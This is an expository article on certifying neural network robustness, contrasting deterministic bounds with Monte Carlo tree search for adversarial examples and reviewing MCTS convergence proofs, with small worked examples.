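# Monte Carlo tree search and deterministic search in the safety verification of neural networks

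## What a robustness certificate has to show

Safety verification of a neural network means proving that no small change to an input alters the network's decision. The network is usually a classifier, which takes an input such as an image, computes a score for each of several classes, and chooses the class with the highest score. Such networks can be accurate on ordinary data and still fail on inputs that differ from it only very slightly. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a road sign that a network classifies as "go right or straight" and, after a slight perturbation, as "go left or straight". *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of these failures to security research by Biggio and colleagues and to independent work by Szegedy and colleagues, who named the altered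 inputs adversarial examples.

Monte Carlo tree search looks for adversarial examples by sampling sequences of small changes to an input and spending more effort on those that look promising. Deterministic methods that compute bounds covering untested inputs can prove that no adversarial examples exist. Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, calls the search falsification and the proof verification, and describes falsification as "good for attacks, no guarantees".

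### Margin, ball and radius

Let x₀ be an original input that the network classifies correctly. The margin at x₀ is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. For a nearby input x, g(x) is the same difference, still using the class predicted for x₀. The decision is unchanged as long as g(x) is positive. When g(x) is zero, another class has an equal score, and a tie counts here as a changed decision.

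Whether a change is "small" depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate (for an image, any single pixel value), the L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates, and the L2 norm is straight-line length. The perturbation ball of radius r contains every input within distance r of x₀. Despite its name, the ball is not always round. With two coordinates, it is a diamond under L1, a circle under L2 and a square under L∞ (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, *SoK*).

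An adversarial example is an input within the allowed distance of x₀ that the network classifies differently from x₀, and the maximum safe radius is the distance from x₀ to the nearest one. Some papers call this distance the minimum adversarial distortion. It measures only the stability of the classification. Brau and colleagues observe that if a network is confidently wrong at some input, a certificate there guarantees that the network stays confidently wrong all around that input.

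Suppose now that somebody produces an adversarial example at distance d. The maximum safe radius is then at most d, and the proof is complete. Anyone can check it by running the network once, and it makes no difference whether the example came from clever optimisation, random sampling or luck. A certified radius r is a proved lower bound on the maximum safe radius, and it is a much larger claim:

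for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ < r, g(x) > 0.

A million tested inputs with positive margins do not show that the margin is positive throughout the rest of the ball, unless some further fact ties the untested inputs to the tested ones. In practice, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, any attack method yields an upper bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, while a lower bound is hard to find.

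The annual competition for verification tools has this asymmetry in its rules. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must prove it, and the organisers check by running the network on its counterexample. A false claim of safety will therefore usually be discovered only if a competitor finds a counterexample. A wrong verdict loses 150 points, while a correct one earns 10 and "unknown" earns nothing. In 2026 the organisers also stopped allowing any tolerance on the input constraints. Under the older rule, one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it with a point slightly outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct.

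### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes. It uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, the most common building block in this literature: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), so a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Its margin is

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.4) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.4).

The original input is (0, 0) and the distance is L∞. At the origin both ReLUs receive −0.4 and output zero, so the margin is 1.

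The line x₁ + x₂ = 0.4 slopes down to the right, and the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.4 slopes up. They cross at (0.4, 0) and divide the plane into four wedges. Each ReLU switches on as x crosses its line, and within each wedge the margin is given by a single linear formula.

| Wedge | ReLUs switched on | Margin | A nearest point with margin 0 | L∞ distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (contains the origin) | neither | 1 | none | none |
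| Upper | x₁ + x₂ − 0.4 | 1.4 − x₁ − x₂ | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 |
| Lower | x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 | 1.4 − x₁ + x₂ | (0.7, −0.7) | 0.7 |
| Right | both | 1.8 − 2x₁ | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |

The maximum safe radius is 0.7. It cannot be larger because the point (0.7, 0.7) has margin exactly zero. If both coordinates of an input are smaller than 0.7 in absolute value, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both below 1.4, so the margin is positive in the upper and lower wedges. The margin is above 1.8 − 1.4 = 0.4 in the right wedge and is 1 in the left wedge. These four wedges cover the open square, so no input in it is adversarial and the radius is at least 0.7.

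Even here, the nearest adversarial example depends on the norm, so a certified radius is almost meaningless unless its norm is stated. The corner point (0.7, 0.7) is about 0.99 away under L2 and 1.4 away under L1, so the nearest adversarial example under either norm is (0.9, 0), at distance 0.9.

Checking every wedge was easy because there were only four. A network with n ReLUs can have as many as 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so one with 72 ReLUs, tiny by practical standards, has up to about 5 × 10²¹. Practical verifiers avoid checking each pattern separately by bounding many together and splitting a group only where its bound is too weak. Even so, deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

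### Certifying from a single point

A Lipschitz constant supplies the missing link between tested and untested inputs. It is a number L that limits how fast the margin can change:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

Substituting the original input x₀ for y in the inequality gives g(x) ≥ g(x₀) − L · ‖x − x₀‖. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖x − x₀‖ < g(x₀)/L, so g(x₀)/L is a certified radius. Weng and colleagues draw this bound as a cone with its tip at height g(x₀) above x₀ and sides that fall with slope −L. The margin g cannot drop below the cone, so the certificate holds out to the distance where the cone reaches zero.

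For L∞ distance, L is the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives at any point. This is because a linear function changes by at most r times the sum of its absolute slopes when every coordinate may move by up to r. ReLU networks have kinks where the derivative does not exist, but Weng and colleagues prove that one-sided directional derivatives can replace it there. In the two-input network, the slopes are (0, 0) in the left wedge, (−1, −1) in the upper, (−1, 1) in the lower and (−2, 0) in the right. The sums of their absolute values are 0, 2, 2 and 2, so L = 2. The margin at the centre is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2.

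One evaluation of the network and one known constant are enough to certify infinitely many inputs, but only up to radius 0.5, while the true radius is 0.7. The Lipschitz bound is calculated as if the margin falls at its maximum rate as soon as the input leaves the origin. The smallest margin in the square of radius r actually stays at 1 until r = 0.2, which accounts for the whole difference between the two radii, and then falls as 1.4 − 2r.

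Overestimating the Lipschitz constant L also shrinks the certified radius. Listing the slopes of every region is infeasible for a large network, so an easier substitute is to multiply the constants of the layers. In the example, each sum inside the ReLUs can change by 2 per unit of L∞ distance, and adding two ReLUs at the output contributes another factor of 2. The product is 4, which reduces the certified radius to 0.25. This overestimates the constant because a change in x₂ pushes one sum up and the other down, so the two can't both rise at their maximum rate. Brau and colleagues call such products overly pessimistic for ordinarily trained networks, and survey ways to build and train networks whose constant is known and small from the start. Their general formula also divides by an extra factor, equal to 2 under L∞, when L describes the class scores rather than the margin, since the winning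 score may fall while the runner-up rises.

Both 0.25 and 0.5 are valid certificates because 4 and 2 are upper limits on the slope. An estimate of L gives no such guarantee. Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates the constant statistically from gradients at randomly sampled points. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and built a counterexample. In front of a fragile network, he put a fine staircase function that rounds each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are almost surely all zero and CLEVER rates the network as very robust. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz, but the samples are about as likely to miss the ramps as they were to miss the jumps.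 Carefully written software can have the same flaw. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found earlier certification programs exploitably unsound in certain circumstances, and noted that many rely on approximation algorithms that do not guarantee a valid bound.

### Sound, complete, exact

A verifier takes a network, an input and a radius, and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never declares an unsafe region safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query in its class. Papers define completeness differently, however. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier complete if it confirms every property that is true. They point out that an attack program that answers "true" whenever its search finds nothing is complete in that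 sense, because it approves every robust region, but it is not sound. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but no more useful.

The two-input network shows that a method can have some of these properties without the others. At radius 0.6 the region is safe, but the one-point Lipschitz test reaches only 0.5 and has to answer "unknown", so it is sound but incomplete. At radius 0.75, adversarial examples fill two small triangles at the right-hand corners of the square. Together the triangles cover 1/225 of the square's area, and 100 inputs drawn uniformly at random miss both about 64 per cent of the time. When that happens, the program can correctly report "nothing found", but not "safe". A randomised search can be entirely reliable about the adversarial examples it finds while establishing nothing about the inputs it skipped.

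A deterministic method makes no random choices, but it may be neither sound nor exact. A gradient attack with a fixed starting point is deterministic and certifies nothing. Multiplying the layer constants is deterministic and sound, but it gives a radius of 0.25, little more than a third of the true radius. A method is exact if it returns the maximum safe radius itself, here 0.7. Randomised methods can support a weaker kind of certificate. Li and colleagues define probabilistic verification as a procedure that refuses to certify a non-robust input with at least a stated probability, such as 99.9 per cent.

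A sound and complete verifier can approximate the exact radius by bisection. Suppose an attack on the two-input network has found the counterexample (0.9, 0), so the radius lies between 0 and 0.9. The verifier confirms that radius 0.45 is safe, then 0.675, but returns a counterexample at 0.7875. After these three queries, the radius is known to lie between 0.675 and 0.7875, and more queries can narrow that range as far as the computing budget allows.

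Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used this procedure to measure how close attacks come to the minimum distance. They trained a network with three layers of 24 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, took 10 images with 9 wrong target labels each, and started from the examples that a strong gradient-based attack had found. Under L∞ the verifier finished on 38 of the 90 cases, where the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the proved minimum averaged 0.038, a gap of about 12 per cent. That is respectable for an attack, but it covers only the cases easy enough to finish. The average also hides large misses, which cannot be identified from the attack's output. For one digit, on a version of the network trained to resist attacks, the true minimum was 21 to 47 per cent smaller than the attack's distance, because gradient descent started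 in the wrong direction and settled in a local minimum.

Lower bounds can also be loose. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared the best certified lower bounds with true minimum distances on small digit classifiers and found a significant gap in every case, larger for deeper networks. Theory suggests that no fast method will close this gap in general. Li and colleagues cite the result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier could certify.

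For networks of realistic size, the usual result is therefore an interval, with a certified radius as the lower bound and the distance to the closest adversarial example found as the upper bound. Anytime algorithms suit this well because a user can stop them at any moment and keep the best bound so far. Each algorithm improves only one of the bounds, however, so running an attack for longer can lower the upper bound but cannot raise the lower one. Wu and colleagues accordingly use deterministic search to raise the lower bound and Monte Carlo tree search to reduce the upper bound.

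## How Monte Carlo tree search looks for adversarial examples

Lowering the upper bound means finding adversarial examples closer to the original input. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, set up this search as a game in which two players alter an image one small change at a time. Their method is black-box, meaning it uses the network's outputs but not its structure, weights or gradients. Wu and colleagues later extended the game.

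### The two-player game

Play starts from the original image. Player I picks a feature, such as a patch of the image. Player II then picks a pixel or a single dimension within that feature and raises or lowers it by a fixed step τ. (A dimension is one number in the input, so a grey pixel has one and a colour pixel has three.) The players repeat this on the altered image until the network assigns it to another class or it leaves the perturbation ball of radius d. The result of the play is the distance between the original image and the final one.

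Wicker and colleagues find the features with SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. This established image-processing method picks out visually distinctive points and gives each a position, a size and a strength. They centre a bell curve on each point, so the search tries pixels near strong points more often. None of this requires querying the network. Wu and colleagues also allow a "grey-box" alternative, which groups the dimensions by how sensitive the network's output is to each.

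In the 2017 game, player I always tries to minimise the distance, while player II may help, oppose or move at random. Wu and colleagues swap these roles, so that player II always minimises the distance and player I either cooperates or competes.

If player I cooperates, both players look for the nearest adversarial example. The value of the game under perfect play is then the distance to the nearest one reachable in steps of size τ, which approximates the maximum safe radius when τ is small enough. Because the players share a goal, a single player could replace them, and the division into features only organises the search.

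If player I competes, it picks features in which it is hard for player II to alter the decision. The value then measures feature robustness, the distance player II needs when player I chooses where changes are allowed. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat. Changing two pixels anywhere in the picture is enough to alter the decision. Within a single feature, it takes three pixels in the sky or the cat, four in the trees and five in the grass. The maximum safe radius is therefore 2, counted in pixels. In the simpler version of the competing game, where player I picks one feature and keeps it, the value is 5.

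The two-input network shows the same difference if each input counts as a feature. Changing x₁ alone brings the margin to zero at distance 0.9, and changing x₂ alone does so at 1.4. A competing player I picks x₂, so the value is 1.4, twice the maximum safe radius of 0.7. An attacker who can move every input by up to 1 will succeed against this network, but one who can move only x₂ by that much will fail.

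### One iteration of the search

Wu and colleagues estimate that the full game tree has roughly 1000²⁰ nodes for small images such as handwritten digits, so no program can explore all of it. Monte Carlo tree search instead explores a growing part of the tree. The method is best known from game-playing programs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), AlphaZero combined it with a neural network that suggests moves and predicts outcomes, and reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi. In the 2017 program, SIFT points serve part of the network's purpose by guiding where the search looks first.

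Every node in the tree stores the number of visits n, the sum r of the final distances reached in those visits, and the closest final input found so far below it. Each iteration of the search has four steps.

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search moves from parent to child until it reaches a leaf, a node without children.
2. Expansion: it adds all of the leaf's children to the tree, one for each possible move.
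3. Rollout: from each new child, both players move at random until play ends.
4. Backpropagation: at the new child and all its ancestors, the search adds 1 to n and the final distance to r. In the cooperative game, it also replaces the stored input wherever the new one is closer.

The choice of child during selection depends on a weight:

d·n/r + √(2 ln N / n)

Here d is the radius of the ball, n is the number of visits to the child, r is the sum of the final distances from those visits, and N is the number of visits to the child's parent. The first term is d divided by the child's average final distance, r/n, so it is large for moves that have tended to end close to the original input. The second term is a bonus for children with few visits. It falls as the child is visited more and rises slowly as the parent's other children are visited.

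The 2017 version rewards each rollout with the inverse of its distance and averages those inverses, so it can rank moves differently from the later formula. Suppose that two rollouts from one move end at distances 1 and 3, and two from another move both end at 2. The average distance is 2 for both moves, so the first term of the later formula is the same for both. The average inverse is 2/3 for the first move and 1/2 for the second, so the older formula favours the first move, which once reached a distance of 1. However, the older formula's rewards are very small when distances are large. An adversarial example 14 pixels away gets a reward of about 0.07, while the bonus for a child with one of its parent's ten visits is about 2.1. The later formula multiplies by d, which puts the two terms on a similar scale.

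### Three iterations on the two-input network

Let the step τ be 0.4 and the L∞ ball have radius d = 1.2, and let the two features be x₁ and x₂. The players cooperate. The rollouts are random, so the table shows one possible run.

| Iteration | Node expanded | Rollout starts from | Final input | Margin | Distance | Closest at root afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | choice of x₁ | (1.2, 0) | −0.6 | 1.2 | |
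| 1 | root | choice of x₂ | (−1.6, 0.4) | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | x₁ | x₁ raised | (0.8, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.8 | |
| 2 | x₁ | x₁ lowered | (−1.6, 0) | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | x₂ | x₂ raised | (1.2, 0.4) | −0.6 | 1.2 | |
| 3 | x₂ | x₂ lowered | (0.8, −0.8) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At first the root is the only leaf, so the search adds a child for each feature, x₁ and x₂, and runs a rollout from each child. The rollout from x₁ raises x₁ three times and reaches an adversarial example at (1.2, 0). The rollout from x₂ raises x₂ once, then lowers x₁ four times and leaves the ball without changing the network's decision.

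In the second iteration, the root has two visits and each child has one. The weights are 1.2/1.2 + √(2 ln 2) ≈ 2.18 for x₁ and 1.2/1.6 + √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.93 for x₂. In this run the search goes to x₁ and adds its two moves. One of the rollouts ends at (0.8, 0.8), which becomes the closest adversarial example at the root.

Before the third iteration, x₁ has three visits with total distance 3.6, x₂ has one with 1.6, and the root has four. The weights are now 1.00 + 0.96 = 1.96 for x₁ and 0.75 + 1.67 = 2.42 for x₂. Although x₁ led to the best result, x₂ has the larger weight because the search has visited it only once. Expanding x₂ finds the mirror image (0.8, −0.8), which is no closer. Nothing closer exists with this step size, because the next smaller distance is 0.4, where every grid input has a margin of at least 0.6. The difference between 0.8 and the true radius of 0.7 comes entirely from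 the step size.

In the cooperative game only the minimum distance matters, but averages guide the search. The average distance for x₁ was 1.2 before the search found (0.8, 0.8) and was still 1.2 afterwards, because the other rollout in the same iteration returned 1.6. The margin does not affect the search until the decision changes, so a rollout that lowers the margin to 0.2 and then leaves the ball counts the same as one that ends equally far away without lowering the margin.

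### Drawing a child or taking the best one

UCT, the standard form of the algorithm, always takes the child with the largest weight. Wu and colleagues instead draw the next child at random, with probability proportional to its weight. In the second iteration above, UCT would choose x₁, which their rule chooses with probability 53 per cent. In the third, UCT would choose x₂, which their rule chooses with probability 55 per cent.

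This makes a large difference over a long run. Suppose the average distances settle at 1.0 for one child and 1.6 for the other, with d still 1.2. The bonuses fade as the visits accumulate, and the weights approach 1.2 and 0.75. UCT would give the worse child a shrinking share of the visits, but the proportional rule keeps giving it about 38 per cent. If a node has hundreds of children with similar averages, the draw is close to uniform. The proportional rule is therefore unlikely to stop sampling a feature because of a few unlucky rollouts. But it never concentrates on the best child as UCT does, so a convergence proof for UCT does not automatically apply to it.

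### Why the stored input gives an upper bound

In the cooperative game, a play that ends inside the ball always ends at an adversarial example. So if the input stored at the root lies within distance d of the original input, it is an adversarial example, and its distance is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. Further iterations can lower this bound but never raise it, because the search replaces the stored input only with a closer one.

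Until the search has found an adversarial example, the stored distance need not be an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. If the ball around the two-input network is shrunk to radius 0.3 and the step stays at 0.4, every play ends after one move, outside the ball, at distance 0.4 and with the original decision unchanged. The stored distance is then 0.4, but the maximum safe radius is 0.7. Wu and colleagues prove that the returned distance is never below the value of the cooperative game. This holds here only because they define that value as slightly more than d when the ball contains no adversarial example.

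They claim the same for the competing game but only sketch the proof, and the argument has a gap. In a rollout, player I also moves at random, so it may pick fragile features that a competent opponent would avoid. On the two-input network, again with radius 1.2 and step 0.4, a player I who always picks x₂ can keep the game going until |x₂| reaches 1.6, which is outside the ball. But if the first rollout from each feature ends at (0.8, 0.8), the root stores 0.8, which is well below the game's value.

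The experiments appear to avoid this problem by computing a bound for each feature separately and taking the largest. For a picture of a ship, the largest L2 bound fell from 2.38 to 1.94, then 1.75, in three iterations, and a different feature was the most robust each time. This procedure needs an adversarial example in every feature. For a speed-limit sign, the search did not find one in at least one feature. Wu and colleagues count that as a win for player I, although a failed search does not prove that the feature is robust.

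### The experiments on digits, objects and traffic lights

Wicker and colleagues tested their program, SafeCV, on 1,000 randomly selected images from each of two standard datasets, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures of animals and vehicles). The program had one minute per image to find a change that led to any wrong class. The players cooperated. Each move changed one pixel and, for simplicity, set its values to the top or bottom of their range instead of shifting them by a small τ.

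The results use the L0 distance, which counts the changed coordinates and ignores the size of each change, so large changes to a few pixels keep the distance small. Wu and colleagues state that their theoretical results do not extend to L0. The distance to an adversarial example is still an upper bound on the maximum safe radius under L0, but the theorems that connect the game's value to that radius do not support the reported distances.

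The tree search's average L0 distance was 14.1 on MNIST and 9 on CIFAR-10. Wicker and colleagues compared this with figures from the paper that introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based method with full access to the network. That attack averaged 8.5 on MNIST and 5.8 on CIFAR-10. An improved version of JSMA, an older attack that changes the most influential pixels first, averaged between 17 and 25. The tree search's distances were smaller than JSMA's but, on MNIST, clearly larger than Carlini–Wagner's.

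The CIFAR-10 comparison is less clear because the figure of 5.8 counts pixels, while Wicker and colleagues describe theirs as a count of dimensions. A colour pixel has three dimensions, so the Carlini–Wagner average is between 5.8 and 17.4 dimensions, and either method could be better. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) still includes a footnote on the same ambiguity, as its CIFAR-10 budget of 120 pixels is equivalent to 360 dimensions.

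Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test of six tools on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with a ten-minute limit. They considered only correctly classified images and counted pixels for every tool.

| Tool | Type of search | MNIST: mean pixels | MNIST: mean seconds | CIFAR-10: mean pixels | CIFAR-10: mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | A* with a heuristic that may overestimate | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
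| Carlini–Wagner | gradient-based optimisation | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | bounds designed for L0 | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | layer-by-layer search | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | Monte Carlo tree search | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | greedy, by saliency map | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

SafeCV changed about four times as many pixels as Carlini–Wagner on MNIST and 2.6 times as many on CIFAR-10. Its MNIST average was almost double the figure in the original paper, with a standard deviation of nearly 18 pixels. DeepGame, Wu and colleagues' own program, had the best MNIST result, but it used A* in this test instead of Monte Carlo tree search, so its result does not show that sampling works. Huang's *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* presents the same table as a comparison of upper bounds.

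Wicker and colleagues also tested the network that won a public contest to recognise red and green traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures, with a score above 90 per cent. Across 1,000 pictures, changing an average of 4.85 of the 37,632 dimensions in each was enough to alter the network's decision. That is fewer than two pixels if each changed pixel accounts for three dimensions. The program took 0.303 seconds per picture, including reading and writing the files. It then tried to change the classification to green for the 500 pictures not already classified that way, and succeeded every time with an average L0 distance of 3.23. In one case, changing a single pixel switched the classification from red to green with 90 per cent confidence.

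This is strong evidence that the network was fragile, and it does not depend on any theorem about the search. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous a car would be, because a real controller would also use other sensors, as Wicker and colleagues acknowledge. A search of a minute or less also does not always produce such small changes. On VGG16, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, the four examples they show took between 113 and 287 changes each.

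### From pixels to words, and newer attacks

Tree search is arguably better suited to replacing words in a sentence than to changing pixels, because the choices are discrete and no gradient leads directly from one word to another. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tree search to bound the safe radius of networks that classify film reviews and news. These networks represent each word as a vector, called its embedding, and the radius is a distance between embeddings.

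In their tree, nodes on the first level change one word, nodes on the second level change two, and so on. The candidates for each word are its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, up to 1,000 or 10,000 of them. The search follows UCT and expands the most "urgent" node, the one whose substitutions cause the largest drop in the network's confidence. This gives the search useful feedback before it finds any adversarial example, unlike in the image game. A filter then discards replacements of the wrong grammatical type. In one example that passed the filter, replacing "U.S." with "China" changed the network's classification of a news item from science and technology to world news.

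The distance to any successful substitution is an upper bound, which La Malfa and colleagues call "possibly loose". They compute the lower bound separately with CNN-Cert and POPQORN, two tools that propagate guaranteed ranges through the network. For some film reviews, this lower bound exceeded the diameter of the whole embedding space, which proves that no single-word substitution can change the decision. In other cases, better sampling cannot fully close the gap between the bounds, because the lower bound must hold for every point in the ball, including points that correspond to no word, whereas the search considers only real words that pass the filter.

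Recent black-box attacks on images use methods other than tree search. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes RIBA, which generates a whole perturbation at once, scores it by how the class probabilities change, and uses the scores to improve the next attempt. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, RIBA succeeded on all 9,498 CIFAR-10 images tested and needed a median of 50 queries to the network, compared with 67 for Square Attack, which adds random coloured squares, and 116 for SimBA, which tries random directions. The paper reviews attacks based on gradient estimation, random search, surrogate models and reinforcement learning, but neither the review nor the tests include tree search.

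Their figures are not directly comparable with those for SafeCV. RIBA stops at the first adversarial example within a fixed L∞ ball and its results are in queries, whereas the tree search is designed to reduce an L0 distance and its results are in pixels and seconds. A user of RIBA would have to repeat the attack with smaller and smaller limits to obtain a tight upper bound. Still, an attack that succeeds in 50 queries uses the class probabilities from every attempt, which the image game discards.

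The closest recent L0 figures come from *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ₀-sparse optimization problems* (2025), which tested three optimisation methods on 100 MNIST images. The methods changed about 11, 17 and 29 pixels on average. SafeCV's averages of 14.1 and 27.96 fall in the same range, but the networks were different, and the number of pixels depends heavily on how a network was trained. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared two gradient-based attacks and found that both generally had to change more pixels to fool networks trained on adversarial examples. The 2017 experiments used networks without such training, so their small L0 distances are a poor guide to adversarially trained networks.

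## What the convergence theorems promise, and how slowly

Writers often say that Monte Carlo tree search converges, and they may mean any of three things. Exhaustion means that the search eventually visits every node of a finite tree, and therefore tries the nearest adversarial example in the tree. Convergence of the average means that the average result stored at the root approaches the value of the game under perfect play. A plateau means that the best result so far has stopped improving.

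A flat curve of best distance against time is poor evidence that a search has found the nearest adversarial example, because every search reaches a plateau. The best distance found so far never increases, and it can take only finitely many values on a finite grid, so it can fall only finitely many times. Even a program that tested the same input a million times would reach a plateau immediately.

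### Exhausting the tree

Wicker and colleagues and Wu and colleagues rely on exhaustion, which demands very little of the search rule. Their search draws each child with a probability proportional to its weight, and every weight is positive. The bonus for neglected children grows too slowly to squeeze the other children out, so the search returns to every child again and again. Repeating this argument level by level shows that the search will, with probability one, sooner or later reach any given node. (The players could raise and lower the same pixel for ever, so a play has no maximum length. But the shortest route to the nearest adversarial grid input is finite, and the argument needs no more than that.)

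The same argument applies to a search that picks every move uniformly at random, so exhaustion is no reason to prefer tree search to blind sampling. Delattre and Fournier (2019), in *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves*, prove that a search they designed for two-player games also finishes in a finite number of steps, even when its assumptions about the game are completely wrong. They call this "not very surprising", since the search eventually visits all the leaves.

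Under the proportional rule, the average does not converge to the value of the game. In the earlier example, where the worse of two children keeps about 38 per cent of the visits, the average at their parent settles near 1.23 instead of the better child's 1.0. The upper bound on the radius still holds, because it comes from the closest stored input, but theorems about averages cannot justify this version of the search.

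The time needed to search the whole tree depends on its size. Wu and colleagues estimate 1000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, nodes for small images and 50000¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹, for ImageNet photographs. Even for the small images, a computer that visited a billion new nodes per second would need about 3 × 10⁴³ years to visit them all. Some nodes repeat the same image, because the tree has a separate route for every order in which the players can make the same changes. Twenty different changes have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but dividing 10⁶⁰ by that number still leaves about 4 × 10⁴¹ different images.

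### Why averages in a tree are hard to analyse

A useful guarantee must show that the search makes good progress long before it has covered the whole search space. Most attempts to prove such a guarantee concern UCT and the average value at the root.

UCT treats each node as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several slot-machine arms, each with an unknown average reward. The player tries to minimise the regret, which is the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. The image game minimises distances, but subtracting a distance from a constant turns it into a reward to maximise.

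The bandit rule behind UCT is UCB1. It pulls the arm with the largest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / s),

where t is the total number of pulls so far and s is the number of pulls of this arm. Suppose that an arm's rewards are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have a fixed average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed average of s rewards falls at least ε below the true one is then at most e^(−2sε²). If ε is set equal to the bonus, this comes to t⁻⁴. The sum of average and bonus is therefore very rarely below the arm's true average, and an arm that the rule neglects is probably a bad one.

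Inside a tree, a node's rewards are not independent and have no fixed average. For example, a node with two leaves worth 0.3 and 0.9 has a value of 0.9 under the best play. If the search has tried each leaf five times, the node's average is 0.6, which is 0.3 too low even though the leaf rewards are not random. The average will rise only as the search chooses the better leaf more often. Coquelin and Munos (2007) point out in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that adding UCT's bonus to such an average does not give a true upper confidence bound on the node's value. The parent's estimates depend on these changing averages, so the same problem occurs at each level up to the root.

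In a deterministic game, a leaf returns the same distance on every visit, so the exploration bonus has no unlucky samples to correct. Delattre and Fournier cite a finding by Lee and colleagues that the best coefficient for the bonus was often zero, and they consider this natural for deterministic games.

### The 2006 proof and its repair

Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT in 2006 and, according to *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024), claimed that the error of the average at the root shrinks in proportion to ln n / n, where n is the number of iterations. *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2022) identifies a gap in the proof. One step was meant to show that large deviations of the regret from its expected value are exponentially unlikely. It used a lemma that requires a kind of conditional independence, which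 the rewards in a tree do not have. The main theorem applies this step level by level, so it is incorrect as stated.

Shah and colleagues doubt that the step can be proved, because exponential concentration can fail even for an ordinary bandit. For example, suppose the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while the other arm always gives 0.5. If the better arm starts with a run of zeros, UCB1 returns to it only when its bonus exceeds about 0.5, so by pull t it has tried that arm only about 8 ln t times. The probability that all of those tries give 0 is 0.4^(8 ln t), or about t^(−7.3), which shrinks as a power of t and not exponentially. Shah and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can do fundamentally better unless it is given the number of pulls in advance.

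Their correction replaces the logarithmic bonus with √(√t / s), multiplied by constants that vary by level, where t is the number of visits to the parent node and s is the number of visits to the child. The new bonus grows faster with t, so the search spends more time on moves that look poor.

To estimate the convergence rate, suppose a move is worse than the best one by Δ. The search keeps trying it until the bonus falls to about Δ, which takes about √n/Δ² visits. Each visit loses Δ, so these visits lower the average over n iterations by about 1/(Δ√n). With the logarithmic bonus, the search stops trying the move after about 2 ln n/Δ² visits, and the loss is about 2 ln n/(Δn), which is the rate claimed in 2006. The repaired proof therefore gives a slower rate. At a million iterations, ln n / n is about 0.000014, while 1/√n is 0.001.

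The theorem of Shah and colleagues is

|E[V̂ₙ] − V*| ≤ γᴴ ε₀ + O(1/√n).

V̂ₙ is the average at the root after n iterations, V* is the true optimal value, and E is the expected value over all possible runs. H is the depth of the tree, γ is a discount factor below 1, and ε₀ is the largest error in the values assigned to the leaves. If the leaves are the ends of plays and their distances are exact, ε₀ is zero and only the last term remains.

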